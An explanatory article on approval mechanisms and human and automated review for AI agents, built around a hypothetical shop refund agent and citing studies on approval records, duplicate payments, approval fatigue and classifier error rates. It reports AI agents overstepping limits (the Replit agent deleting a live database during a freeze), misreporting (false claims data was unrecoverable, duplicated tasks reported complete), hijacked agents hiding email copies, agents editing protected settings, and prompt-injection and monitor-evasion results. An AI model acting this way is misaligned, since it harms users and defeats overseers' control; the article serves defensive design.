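The shop's rate limit and daily budget cover refunds of $100 or less. A larger refund needs an approval, which is a recorded decision by an authorized reviewer to allow a specified action. The prototype's console prompt doesn't create this record.

Suppose a customer orders two coffee machines at $500 each and one arrives broken. The agent looks up the order and requests a $500 refund. A valid approval would record that at 14:05 the support manager permitted one $500 refund on order 8120, to be issued before 18:00 to the card used for the purchase.

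| What the shop has | Why it doesn't approve this refund |
|---|---|
| The customer's request for her money back | She can't authorize spending from the shop's account |
| An instruction in the prompt to ask a manager about large refunds | No manager has decided anything, and the model may ignore it |
| A click on "OK" | The click may not identify the person, the order or the amount |
| A standing permission for refunds up to $100 | It doesn't cover $500, and nobody looked at this case |

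The shop relies on a standing permission for its 38 small refunds a day, but such a permission can stay in force after the reason for granting it is gone. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) lists a failure in which an old "always allow" overrides a newer prohibition. The remedy is to check prohibitions first, though the harness described there doesn't yet do so in every case.

Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, set two conditions for an approval to protect anything. A hijacked agent must be unable to produce the approval, and the approval must apply to exactly the action that runs. They take the second condition from European payment rules, under which a customer's confirmation code becomes invalid if the amount or payee changes from what she saw.

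### Why a written prohibition isn't enough

In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database during a freeze on changes. Its user was Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses. According to SaaStr, the agent ignored eleven warnings in capital letters and deleted 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent wrote that it had violated instructions not to proceed without human approval.

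Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed in a post quoted by NDTV that the agent had deleted production data while working in development, which "should never be possible". The agent's explanations are as unreliable as the one in the PocketOS case. It said it had "panicked instead of thinking", according to Tom's Hardware, and told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he then restored it.

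The freeze existed only as text. SaaStr says Replit offered no way to enforce one, and that SaaStr's own team hadn't realized the development and live versions of the app shared a database. Masad's team began separating the two. Replit's documentation now describes agent sessions that connect to the development database while the published app uses the production one. This separation would have protected the data, but as SaaStr points out, it doesn't enforce a code freeze. Enforcing one would require a program that rejects every change until an authorized person permits it.

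Other developers rely on text in the same way. Claude Code reads a project's instructions from a CLAUDE.md file and also supports deny rules, which block a command before it runs. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (Yan, 2026) measured how many security rules in 481 public CLAUDE.md files had a matching built-in control. A language model picked out 870 security rules, and two security practitioners independently checked a sample of 180 passages. When a control had to cover the whole rule, 4.4% of the rules had a match (95% confidence interval 2.6–6.7%). The share was about 14% under a looser human standard and about 17% under the model's own labels.

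A deny rule can enforce "Do not run rails credentials" because the sentence names a command, but no built-in control can enforce "Never commit secrets", because that requires a program to read the content of each change. Even by the model's lenient labels, only about 7% of rules about authorization and approval matched a built-in control, compared with about 32% of rules on destructive commands.

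Yan didn't examine teams' own scripts, which may enforce some rules that have no built-in control. The search also missed about a third of the rules in the files. Still, a developer who writes a rule in CLAUDE.md gets no sign of whether anything will enforce it.

Written rules affect models unevenly. *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits* (2026) tested whether GPT-5.6 would change six protected settings. With no rule, it did so in 17 of 36 runs where the request named a setting and 8 of 36 where it didn't. When the prompt named the settings the model must not change, those counts were 0 and 10. When the prompt instead described the forbidden effects, they were 19 and 0. With a check in code, the model made 26 attempts to change the settings in 72 runs, and none succeeded.

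Rules files can also make an agent perform worse. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), adding one lowered the hidden-test score of one of four coding agents by a third, while the other three agents' scores barely changed. The agents rarely tried to cross the forbidden boundaries, so a team that saw no violations for a few weeks could easily conclude that its file was working.

### From request to decision

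At the shop, the refund service can enforce the $100 threshold because every refund passes through it. The coffee machine refund would go like this:

1. The model requests the refund. The service finds that the amount exceeds $100, confirms that the order belongs to the customer, and saves the exact request in a database as pending. The agent receives a reference number.
2. The agent tells the customer that her refund is awaiting review. The harness saves the state of the ticket and ends the run.
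3. The service sends the request to the support manager, who logs in to a page that the agent can't reach.
4. She approves it or denies it with a reason. If she doesn't answer within two hours, the service also asks the shop's owner. If neither has answered by 18:00, the request expires and nobody gets paid.
5. After an approval, the service checks the facts again and pays from the saved request.
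6. The harness reloads the ticket and adds the result, and the agent writes to the customer.

*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a similar pause, in which the system saves the tool's name and arguments and later resumes from that point. If they are saved to a database, the server can restart during the wait without losing the request. Paying from the saved copy also avoids asking the model to write the request again, since it might write something different.

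The threshold has to apply to the total refunded on an order. Otherwise the agent could avoid review by issuing five refunds of $100.

The approval record needs enough detail for code to enforce it and for a person to understand it months later.

| Field | In this example | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Action and all arguments | Refund $500 on order 8120 to the original card | Someone can change the amount or card after the decision |
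| Requester | The support agent, for the customer on this ticket | A person can approve their own request |
| Evidence shown | Order total, earlier refunds, courier's report | Nobody can reconstruct what the manager relied on |
| Reviewer and authority | The support manager, who may approve up to $1,000 | Anyone who reaches the button can spend the shop's money |
| Decision, reason and time | Approved at 14:05, machine damaged in transit | The agent can't explain a denial to the customer |
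| Expiry | 18:00 the same day | A forgotten approval still works next month |
| Permitted uses | One | One decision can pay several times |

The service should build the review page from the saved request and the shop's own databases. Kodathala and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to email a report to his boss. The agent has been hijacked and adds a hidden copy to an outsider, then describes the email accurately except for the copy. A reviewer who reads only that description can't detect the copy. In their test of MCP's approval forms, a payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another produced identical requests, because the tool's server wrote the text. The page can still show the agent's explanation in a box marked as unverified. Even with a clear page, the reviewer may miss a bad refund.

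The reviewer must also be someone other than the requester. Kodathala and colleagues describe a test in which an agent asked for confirmation twice before a destructive reset. Both answers came from the person who had requested the reset and didn't own the system. The shop should identify the reviewer from a staff login and refuse an approval from whoever asked for the refund. If the support manager asks the agent to refund her own order, the owner has to decide. The approval page must also reject the agent's credentials so that the agent can't approve its own requests.

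A useful denial includes a reason. In *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 100 tasks with attacks. The agents completed 9 safely after a bare refusal, 37 when the refusal included structured feedback, and 55 when they used the reason to replan. The shop could reply that the customer needs to send a photograph, but it shouldn't reveal its fraud rules, since the reply may reach a fraudster.

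After a denial, the service should refuse the same request unless something relevant has changed, and it should merge duplicate requests. Otherwise an agent could keep asking until a tired manager agreed. In five agent frameworks that Kodathala and colleagues tested, a single model turn created 20 pending approvals. They could measure this flooding in seven mechanisms, and none had a limit on it.

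### Changes between approval and payment

Suppose the manager approves the refund at 14:05, but the payment service is down until 16:00. Meanwhile, the customer calls and an employee refunds her by hand. The approval hasn't expired and the arguments are the same, but the shop no longer owes the money.

*Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) handles this by tying an approval to the state of the task as well as its arguments. If someone approves payment of an invoice and the company then blocks the supplier, the approval no longer permits the payment. For the coffee machine, the refund service should confirm just before paying that:

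- the arguments match the approved ones;
- the order still has at least $500 left to refund;
- nobody has blocked the customer's account or revoked the approval;
- the agent and the reviewer still have the authority they had at 14:05.

The shop has to choose these facts in advance. If every change to the order record voided the approval, a corrected spelling in the delivery address would send the refund back to the manager.

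A short expiry time can't replace these checks. *Approved Too Late* (2026) reexamined decisions by automated guards in five simulated systems. A shift of eight time steps changed between 5.3% and 48.4% of the decisions, depending on the system. An approval might be valid for only seconds for a warehouse robot but all afternoon for a refund.

Popular frameworks leave much of this to the developer. According to *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026), LangChain's approval component and the OpenHands toolkit don't reread the approval policy or outside facts when an approved tool runs. The paper also examines 17 published security advisories about actions that exceeded what someone had approved. In five, the approval stayed in effect after a later change, such as a change to a script. In the other 12, the product did more than the approval named, displayed or recorded, even without a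 later change.

Kodathala and colleagues tested whether anyone could alter an action after its approval. Of the eight mechanisms they could measure, three prevented it, one partly prevented it and four allowed it. LangGraph and Agno run whatever arguments are in the saved conversation state when the run resumes, so a program with access to that state could raise the $500 the manager approved to $900. Developers can prevent this themselves by comparing a saved copy of the approved request with the one about to run.

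### Paying the same $500 twice

A single-use token seems to guarantee a single refund, but it guarantees only that nobody can use that particular token again. For the coffee machine, the failure could happen in this order:

1. The manager approves one $500 refund, and the shop's authorization server issues token A for it.
2. The refund service uses token A, and the payment service refunds $500. Its confirmation gets lost on the way back.
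3. The agent receives a timeout and requests the refund again.
4. The authorization server finds the manager's approval and issues token B.
5. Token B is new, so the refund service accepts it. The customer receives another $500.

The shop's check for earlier refunds won't catch the second refund, because its order database never recorded the first one. The payment service might block refunds that exceed what the customer paid, but she paid $1,000 for two machines, so a second $500 refund is within the limit.

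Xu and colleagues call this semantic replay, in which one authorization is used more times than it should be even though each token works only once. Their system, CapLease, prevents it by counting uses of the approval itself. It keeps a durable record of the exact action, the reviewer's confirmation and the number of permitted uses. A repeated request for the same action and confirmation returns the existing record instead of creating a new allowance.

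Each permitted use moves through three states. It is Issued after the approval, Prepared once the service has claimed it for execution, and Committed when the payment service returns a matching receipt. Only one worker can move a use from Issued to Prepared. At that moment the system calculates an idempotency key from the record's number, the number of the use and the name of the tool, so every retry has the same key.

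With this record, the lost confirmation is harmless. When the agent requests the refund again, the service finds the use already Prepared, resends the original request with the original key, and marks the use Committed once the payment service returns the earlier result. The payment service recognizes the key, so it does not pay again.

The same states tell the shop what to do after a crash.

| State found after a restart | What may have happened | What the service should do |
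|---|---|---|
| Issued | It hasn't sent the request | Recheck the facts, then proceed; the manager can still revoke |
| Prepared | The customer may or may not have the money | Resend with the same key |
| Committed | The payment service confirmed the refund | Return the stored result and don't resend |

For an approval that permits b uses, the guarantee is

payments ≤ uses claimed ≤ uses issued ≤ b

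Keeping one record for each confirmation limits the issued uses to b. Only one worker can claim each use, so the claims can't exceed the uses issued. The idempotency key keeps payments from exceeding claims.

If the other coffee machine breaks a week later, the customer may deserve another $500 refund on the same order. The action looks identical, but the manager has to confirm it separately, which creates a new record. But if she double-clicks the approval button, both clicks must count as one confirmation, or the shop would have two valid approvals.

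The record has to be in a database outside the conversation. Shah and Kathrotia recommend keeping each approval's number, time and execution count there because harnesses sometimes roll a run back to an earlier point. A rollback can erase the evidence that the agent has used an approval. Kodathala and colleagues found five mechanisms by which an approved action ran again after such a rollback. The database also needs protection against tampering, since anyone who could change a record from Prepared back to Issued could release the money again.

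### How often agents ask again

Xu and colleagues gave agents built on three model families 282 high-risk actions, such as payments and password changes. They ran each action three times per model family with each of four uncertain outcomes, for a total of 10,152 runs. In 4,036 runs (39.8%), the agent proposed an equivalent action again. The rate was 58.0% after a lost acknowledgement, 46.0% after a timeout, 31.0% after an ambiguous result and 24.0% after a delegation or restart. It varied little among model families, from 36% to 44%.

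Every run included an uncertain result, so these rates apply only after something has gone wrong. They count proposals, not duplicate payments. If the shop lost one confirmation in every 1,000 refunds, a 58% rate would mean about one repeat request in every 1,700 refunds.

The team then compared CapLease with other controls on 282 workflows that combined several kinds of failure. Progent, PACT and AIRGuard check whether an action is allowed. SUDP issues a single-use grant for one exact operation. Server Ledger, the team's own variant, keeps the same durable records as CapLease but stores all the details on the server.

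| System | Unauthorized first action | Altered arguments | New token for a used approval | Same token or grant used twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | 11.0% | 17.0% | 100% | 100% |
| PACT | 1.4% | 3.2% | 100% | 100% |
| AIRGuard | 1.1% | 2.5% | 100% | 100% |
| SUDP | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Authority check with CapLease | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Server Ledger | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The figures are the share of attempts that got through. The 100% rates are partly because the other systems are not designed to count uses across tokens. The tie between CapLease and Server Ledger is more informative, because it means the shop could get the same protection from an ordinary database table without adopting a new kind of token.

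The extra steps took 0.92 milliseconds on average, and 95% of operations finished within 1.41 milliseconds, which is negligible compared with the hours a manager may take to decide. The team also ran 12,000 tests in which they killed and restarted processes at different points, and CapLease produced no duplicate effects as long as the receiving system honoured the key.

### Conditions for the guarantee

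The service must recognize two requests for the same refund even if the model writes them differently, for example "$500" and "500.00 USD". Xu and colleagues tested this on 324 pairs of equivalent calls. Rules written for each tool cut the share of pairs that the system failed to match from 13.9% to 0.9%. The system also never treated two different actions as the same in another 324 pairs. The shop can avoid most of the problem by having the model supply only an order number and an amount in cents.

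The system also depends on correct descriptions of its tools. When the team labelled tools that change things as read-only, 9,302 of 9,584 test cases (97.1%) ended in an unsafe action. A digital signature on the description doesn't catch a mistake by the developer who signed it. The shop should have a second person review any change to a tool's description, and require approval for any tool that has no description.

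The payment service must also honour the idempotency key. Otherwise, CapLease can still limit how many uses the shop claims, but a resent request may pay the refund again. An alternative is to check whether the refund happened before retrying. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine models on simulated services in 25,930 runs. The six strongest duplicated an action in 0.5% of cases where the service had acted but its reply had timed out. This rate may be so far below the 58% in Xu's team's results because Li's agents were instructed to do everything exactly once and could usually look up what had happened.

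Those agents did much worse if the original request was still in progress when they checked. In 56% of cases, they found no refund, sent another, and then both went through. When the network delivered a request twice without any error, the duplicate rate was 74%, since the agents had no reason to check. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed.

Li also proves that no amount of checking can solve the problem if a request may be delayed indefinitely. An agent that always resends a lost refund request within ten minutes will also resend one that is delayed by eleven minutes, because the two cases look the same to it for the first ten. The customer then gets paid twice. Waiting works if the longest possible delay is short and known. With delays of up to two hours, agents that waited an hour before checking still produced duplicates in 16% of runs.

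When Li let every simulated service accept keys, the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key out of the first attempt or changed it on a retry. Some models are also easily confused by how a prompt labels keys. In *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026), GPT-5.6 Luna reused the right key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt called a spare key an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 when the prompt called it a "Candidate recovery key". The refund service should therefore create the key and keep it away from the model.

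Calculating the key from the approval record avoids the duplicate and missed refunds that a time-based key can cause. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) calculates the key from the agent, the action, its contents and a block of time. If the blocks were an hour long, a refund sent at 10:59 and retried at 11:01 would have two different keys and could pay twice. Two genuine $500 refunds to the same customer in the same block would share a key, and the customer would receive only one.

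If the payment service ignores keys, the shop should treat each approval as used once it sends the request, even if the call fails. *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing agent permissions, follows this rule. A manager who approves another attempt could still pay the customer twice, so the review page should show that the first attempt may have succeeded. Before approving, the manager should check the payment company's records and, if the first request isn't there, ask the company whether it is still in progress.

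## How well human and automated reviewers catch dangerous actions

An approval record can prove that the support manager permitted a $500 refund at 14:05, but not that she read the request. If she clicks "approve" on everything, the shop will have complete records and no protection. A person will stop a dangerous action only if five things are true:

1. The action reaches a reviewer.
2. The reviewer can tell what it will do.
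3. She pays attention to it.
4. She has time to check it.
5. She is free to refuse it.

All five conditions have to hold for the same action. If each held for 90% of dangerous actions, independently of the others, all five would hold for only 59%.

### Actions that never reach a reviewer

Coding agents usually ask before running a command, but many users turn off some or all of these prompts. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule by June 2026 that lets some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules cover anything run through Python or another scripting language, which is nearly the same as allowing every command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off entirely.

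*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents harming users' files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 of those the user had let actions through automatically.

Some of these users supervise by interrupting the agent instead of approving each action. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, describes Anthropic data in which experienced users approved everything automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5%. A programmer can interrupt an agent that spends half an hour editing files, but a refund goes out before anyone can object.

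At the shop, nobody reviews the 38 smaller refunds or the roughly 400 replies, though a reply containing another customer's address could do more harm than a mistaken $150 refund.

### Whether the reviewer can understand the action

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), which compares approval designs, reports that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. A prompt for `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains. Uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of the 105 file-damage cases.

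Reading a command carefully doesn't always reveal everything it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a user who told an agent to run a deployment tool, which also replaced the project's source code with a comment. In another case, a database update also deleted three tables. Both commands were exactly what the user had requested, and Claude Code's automated reviewer allowed them. *Shall We Approve?* proposes running the command in a sandbox first and giving the approver, in this case a language model, a report of its effects. For the database update, the report showed the file shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes. A typical decision with the report took 3.2 seconds, about as long as without it.

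Knowledge of the subject matters too. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues had 36 people complete Python tasks with a coding agent that sometimes wrote faulty code. When the faulty code passed the visible checks, participants fixed it in only 28 of 71 tasks. In 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Advanced programmers caught 57% of these hidden faults and beginners 17%, though one group had only seven people and the other six. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The shop should therefore pick a reviewer who knows its orders and refund rules, even if she knows little about AI.

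A refund is much easier to understand than a shell command. The manager can compare $500 with the order total and the courier's report in a minute or two, but she can't tell whether the coffee machine is really broken.

### Attention and approval fatigue

People who receive many approval prompts tend to stop examining them, which is called approval fatigue. Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts for individual actions but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents. A careful reviewer would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% of the actions were safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. People may also reject a plan because they would prefer a different design, not because it is dangerous. To measure attention, someone has to plant a dangerous request and count how many reviewers refuse it.

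Anthropic compared human and automated reviewers through a research vendor, which recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it ran nothing harmful. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused, while auto mode, Anthropic's automated reviewer, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two caught the command, which is enough to calculate how often both or neither did.

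| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the testers or auto mode could have stopped a command, together they would have stopped 943, only six more than auto mode alone. Testers refused 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked and 5% of those it allowed. Commands that were hard for the classifier seem to have been hard for people too, so a person clicking through prompts would add little as a backup.

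Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's refusal rate stayed the same. Fatigue seems to matter, but testers approved most dangerous commands even early in a session, so fewer prompts alone wouldn't have solved the problem.

There are good reasons to distrust the exact numbers. Anthropic was testing its own product as it prepared to make it the default. The codebase was artificial, and testers had nothing to lose if a command destroyed it. A developer protecting her own company's database would probably review commands more carefully. The experiment also counted only dangerous commands, so a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Auto mode's 89% is therefore impressive only if it rarely blocks harmless actions, which Anthropic measured separately. Willison notes that it still let 11% of the dangerous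 commands through. A better experiment might well shrink auto mode's 75-point lead over human reviewers, but seems unlikely to reverse it.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, perhaps according to the kind of work they were doing, and a language model graded the harm.

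Independent studies also find that human review is weak, though their results are less extreme. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested.

| How participants controlled the assistant | Unrequested actions blocked | Prompts per person |
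|---|---|---|
| Approved or denied every action | 59.6% | 18 |
| A model allowed some actions and escalated the rest | 53.9% | 10 |
| Set their own rules in advance: allow, ask or never | 39.6% | 10.9 |

The model in the second group escalated all seven unrequested actions, so every failure there came from a participant who was asked about an action and approved it. In the third group, participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions when the assistant asked. Some of these approvals were reasonable, such as letting the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nearly everyone did. But 43% of the second group also let it read their private messages. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, which may partly explain why these participants refused much more often than Anthropic's testers.

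Developers who review code carefully can still approve an agent's actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. That difference could be due to chance. The sample wasn't representative and the developers reported their own habits, so the true figures could be higher or lower.

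Seeing a task fail makes reviewers more attentive, but only briefly. In Dissanayake's study, participants caught 12 of 24 hidden faults when the previous task had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one successful task came between the failure and the hidden fault. The samples are small, but they suggest that a manager who catches a fraudulent refund on Monday may not be any more alert on Thursday.

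### Time and freedom to refuse

In Wu's survey, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the code agents produce. Practitioners interviewed and surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described giving up reviewing what their agents did because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. Dissanayake's participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the hidden fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went into fixing the fault, so the difference doesn't prove that slower reviewers catch more.

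With two large refunds a day, the shop's manager has time to spend ten minutes on each. She may still feel unable to refuse one if the owner judges her by how quickly she closes tickets and the customer has already complained twice. Approving takes one click, while refusing means writing an explanation and dealing with the customer. None of these studies measured that pressure directly, though *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that repeated approval may reflect a need to keep work moving more than growing trust. The shop can reduce the pressure by leaving refused requests out of the manager's speed targets.

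Refusing one request may not be enough, because agents often try another way after a denial. A minute later, the reviewer might get a differently worded command with the same effect.

### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk AI systems, a category that includes many systems used in employment, education and migration. For these the rules apply from 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The text is in the European Commission's *Article 14*. A provider has to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversee it must be able to:

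- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse it;
- stop the system safely.

These requirements cover understanding, attention and the power to refuse, but Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every action. Oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The strictest rule is for remote biometric identification: two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. That rule has exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

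The shop's refund agent probably isn't a high-risk system. If the shop built another agent to screen job applicants, that one probably would be.

The clause on automation bias may achieve little if companies rely on training to meet it. In Wu's survey, 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This gives little reason to expect a warning to make people careful, though it doesn't show that awareness makes them careless, since some may have learned of the risks through their own mistakes.

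Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that developers tell users to check an agent's work without giving them the means to do it. They also cite the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that automation erodes the skills people need when the automation fails. A support manager who no longer handles ordinary refunds will gradually get worse at spotting unusual ones. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and keeping their skills in use, so the shop could have its manager process a few refunds by hand each week.

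### How Anthropic's classifier works

Auto mode is now the built-in starting mode in Claude Code on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how it handles a tool call:

1. Tools that can't change anything, such as file searches, run without review. So do commands covered by a user's narrow rules. Auto mode suspends broad rules, such as permission to run any Python script.
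2. Edits to files inside the project also run without review, because the developer can inspect them later through version control.
3. Everything else goes to a classifier, a language model that answers only whether to block the action. Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
4. If it answers yes, the model considers the same material again, this time reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision.
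5. After a block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to take over. If nobody is available, the run ends.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence the classifier's decisions, and instructions hidden in a web page can't reach the classifier directly. A separate filter scans tool results for such instructions and warns the agent.

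Anthropic published these error rates in March 2026:

| | Ordinary actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | Real overeager actions missed (52) | Made-up data thefts missed (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

In an overeager action, the agent tries to help but exceeds what the user authorized, for example by using a password it found. The second check greatly reduces needless blocks but also lets more dangerous actions through. Because the test included only 52 overeager actions, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. A request to "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), for instance, doesn't authorize the agent to overwrite the project's history.

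Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked it with artificial examples, and Anthropic changed it in response. Apollo then tested it again, including on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. These attacks differ from the 52 overeager actions, so the 7% is not comparable with the 17% miss rate on those actions.

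Another company, Trajectory Labs, made 720 prompt injection attempts against three Claude models running in auto mode, and none succeeded. But without auto mode, only 0.09% of attempts against the latest Claude models succeeded, so almost all the resistance came from the models themselves. The test is more informative about OpenAI's equivalent of auto mode, because attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19% of the time with full access and 5.8% with automated review. OpenAI has since updated that reviewer.

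Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, and its March post said auto mode was no substitute for careful human review there. An engineer checking one change to her own company's servers would probably catch more than the 13.6% of dangerous commands that people caught in the experiment, because she has fewer prompts to review, knows more and has far more to lose than those testers. The experiment can't show how much more she would catch.

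### Rules the reviewer never received

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the automated reviewers in three products and got much worse results than Anthropic did (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*). They used tasks such as deleting old files or cancelling jobs, where the request left some limits unstated. They recorded each agent's actions and had the reviewers judge them twice, the second time with an added sentence stating the limits.

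| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved, original request | With limits stated | Permitted actions blocked, original request | With limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

In the original runs, the reviewers approved 54%, 93% and 80%. Reviewers' decisions can vary from one attempt to the next, and there were only 24 out-of-scope actions for Claude Code.

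Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor the earlier tool results. For instance, a user asked an agent to delete old files without saying that it should delete only his own. No reviewer, human or automated, could reliably enforce that rule without being told about it. When the agents repeated the complete tasks with the limits stated, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. However, Yang and colleagues chose a deliberately ambiguous benchmark, and the sentences they added to state the limits were always complete and correct, while a company's own written rules would have gaps.

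Using a stronger model didn't reliably reduce misses. Codex and Qwen Code missed slightly more dangerous actions with a stronger model. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to answer any of the second-check requests, and Claude Code blocks an action when it gets no answer. Codex's reviewer also approved 16 actions that it had rated as poorly authorized, mostly on the grounds that they were small or reversible.

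Yang and colleagues also found that hiding tool results from the classifier can make it miss out-of-scope actions. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, while the owner's name appears in an earlier result. When the team ran a version of the review procedure on several models, reviewers who had the rules but not the results missed 60% of out-of-scope cancellations, compared with 4% when they had both. But an attacker can plant instructions in those results. The shop can avoid both problems by having ordinary code look up who owns an order and give the reviewer only that fact.

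Auto mode accepts the user's messages as authorization, but the shop's customers can't authorize refunds, so the shop's reviewer would have to use the shop's written rules to judge whether an action is allowed.

### Choosing what to review

Applied to the support agent, four common approaches produce very different workloads.

| Approach | Decisions for a person each day | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
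| Review every action | 2,400 | Twelve seconds for each |
| Review by risk tier | 2 | Nobody checks the lower tiers beforehand |
| Review a plan for each ticket | 400 | The agent may not follow the plan |
| Automated review with escalation | About 12, plus the 2 large refunds | The reviewer misses some actions, and people approve others |

Reviewing every action is the worst choice here. At five calls a minute, a reviewer would see 50 prompts in ten minutes, and by their 50th prompt Anthropic's testers were refusing only 5% of dangerous commands. The reviewer would also have to spot the two large refunds among 2,398 other requests.

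Risk-tiered review gives more checking to actions that could do more harm, so the tiers should depend on possible damage rather than a convenient percentage. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Microsoft's argument that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro describes a prototype that approved the routine 90% of actions and sent the sensitive ones to a person. If the shop sent 10% of its calls to the manager, she would get 240 a day, or one every two minutes. An engineer at the software company Gusto decides what to review by its consequences, and checks each call himself when the agent works on production infrastructure.

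The shop's $100 threshold already splits refunds into two tiers, but nobody reviews the lower one. Staff could check a random four of the 38 small refunds the next morning. The sample would have only an 11% chance of including a single bad refund, but a 72% chance of including at least one of ten. This would take little staff time and could reveal a systematic fault, though too late to prevent the first day's losses.

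Reviewers engage more with plans, judging by the 39% rejection rate, but a plan doesn't bind the agent. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they plan work with their agents as well as checking it afterwards. Mitchell and colleagues report that such developers sometimes treat the plan as a reliable guide to what the agent will do. For an ordinary ticket, a plan would hardly be shorter than the work itself. A plan would suit the refunds for the 60 faulty kettles much better, because the manager could approve one list of 60 orders at $30 each, and the refund service would refuse any order or amount that wasn't on it.

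Automated review would be useful for the replies, since simple code can't detect when an email promises something the shop doesn't offer. Suppose one call in 1,000 is dangerous and the shop's reviewer matches Anthropic's March error rates. Each day, it would block about two dangerous calls and ten harmless ones, and it would miss a dangerous one every two or three days. If the manager had to decide on all 12 blocked calls, five out of six would be false alarms, which would lead to approval fatigue.

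She might also approve the dangerous ones that the classifier caught. If she let through 46% of them, as Yan's participants did, the share of all dangerous ones stopped would fall from 83% to 45%. The shop should therefore block clear violations outright, as auto mode does with some attempts to send secrets outside the company, and escalate only the cases where a person has information the classifier lacks. For most false alarms, the agent can rewrite the reply.

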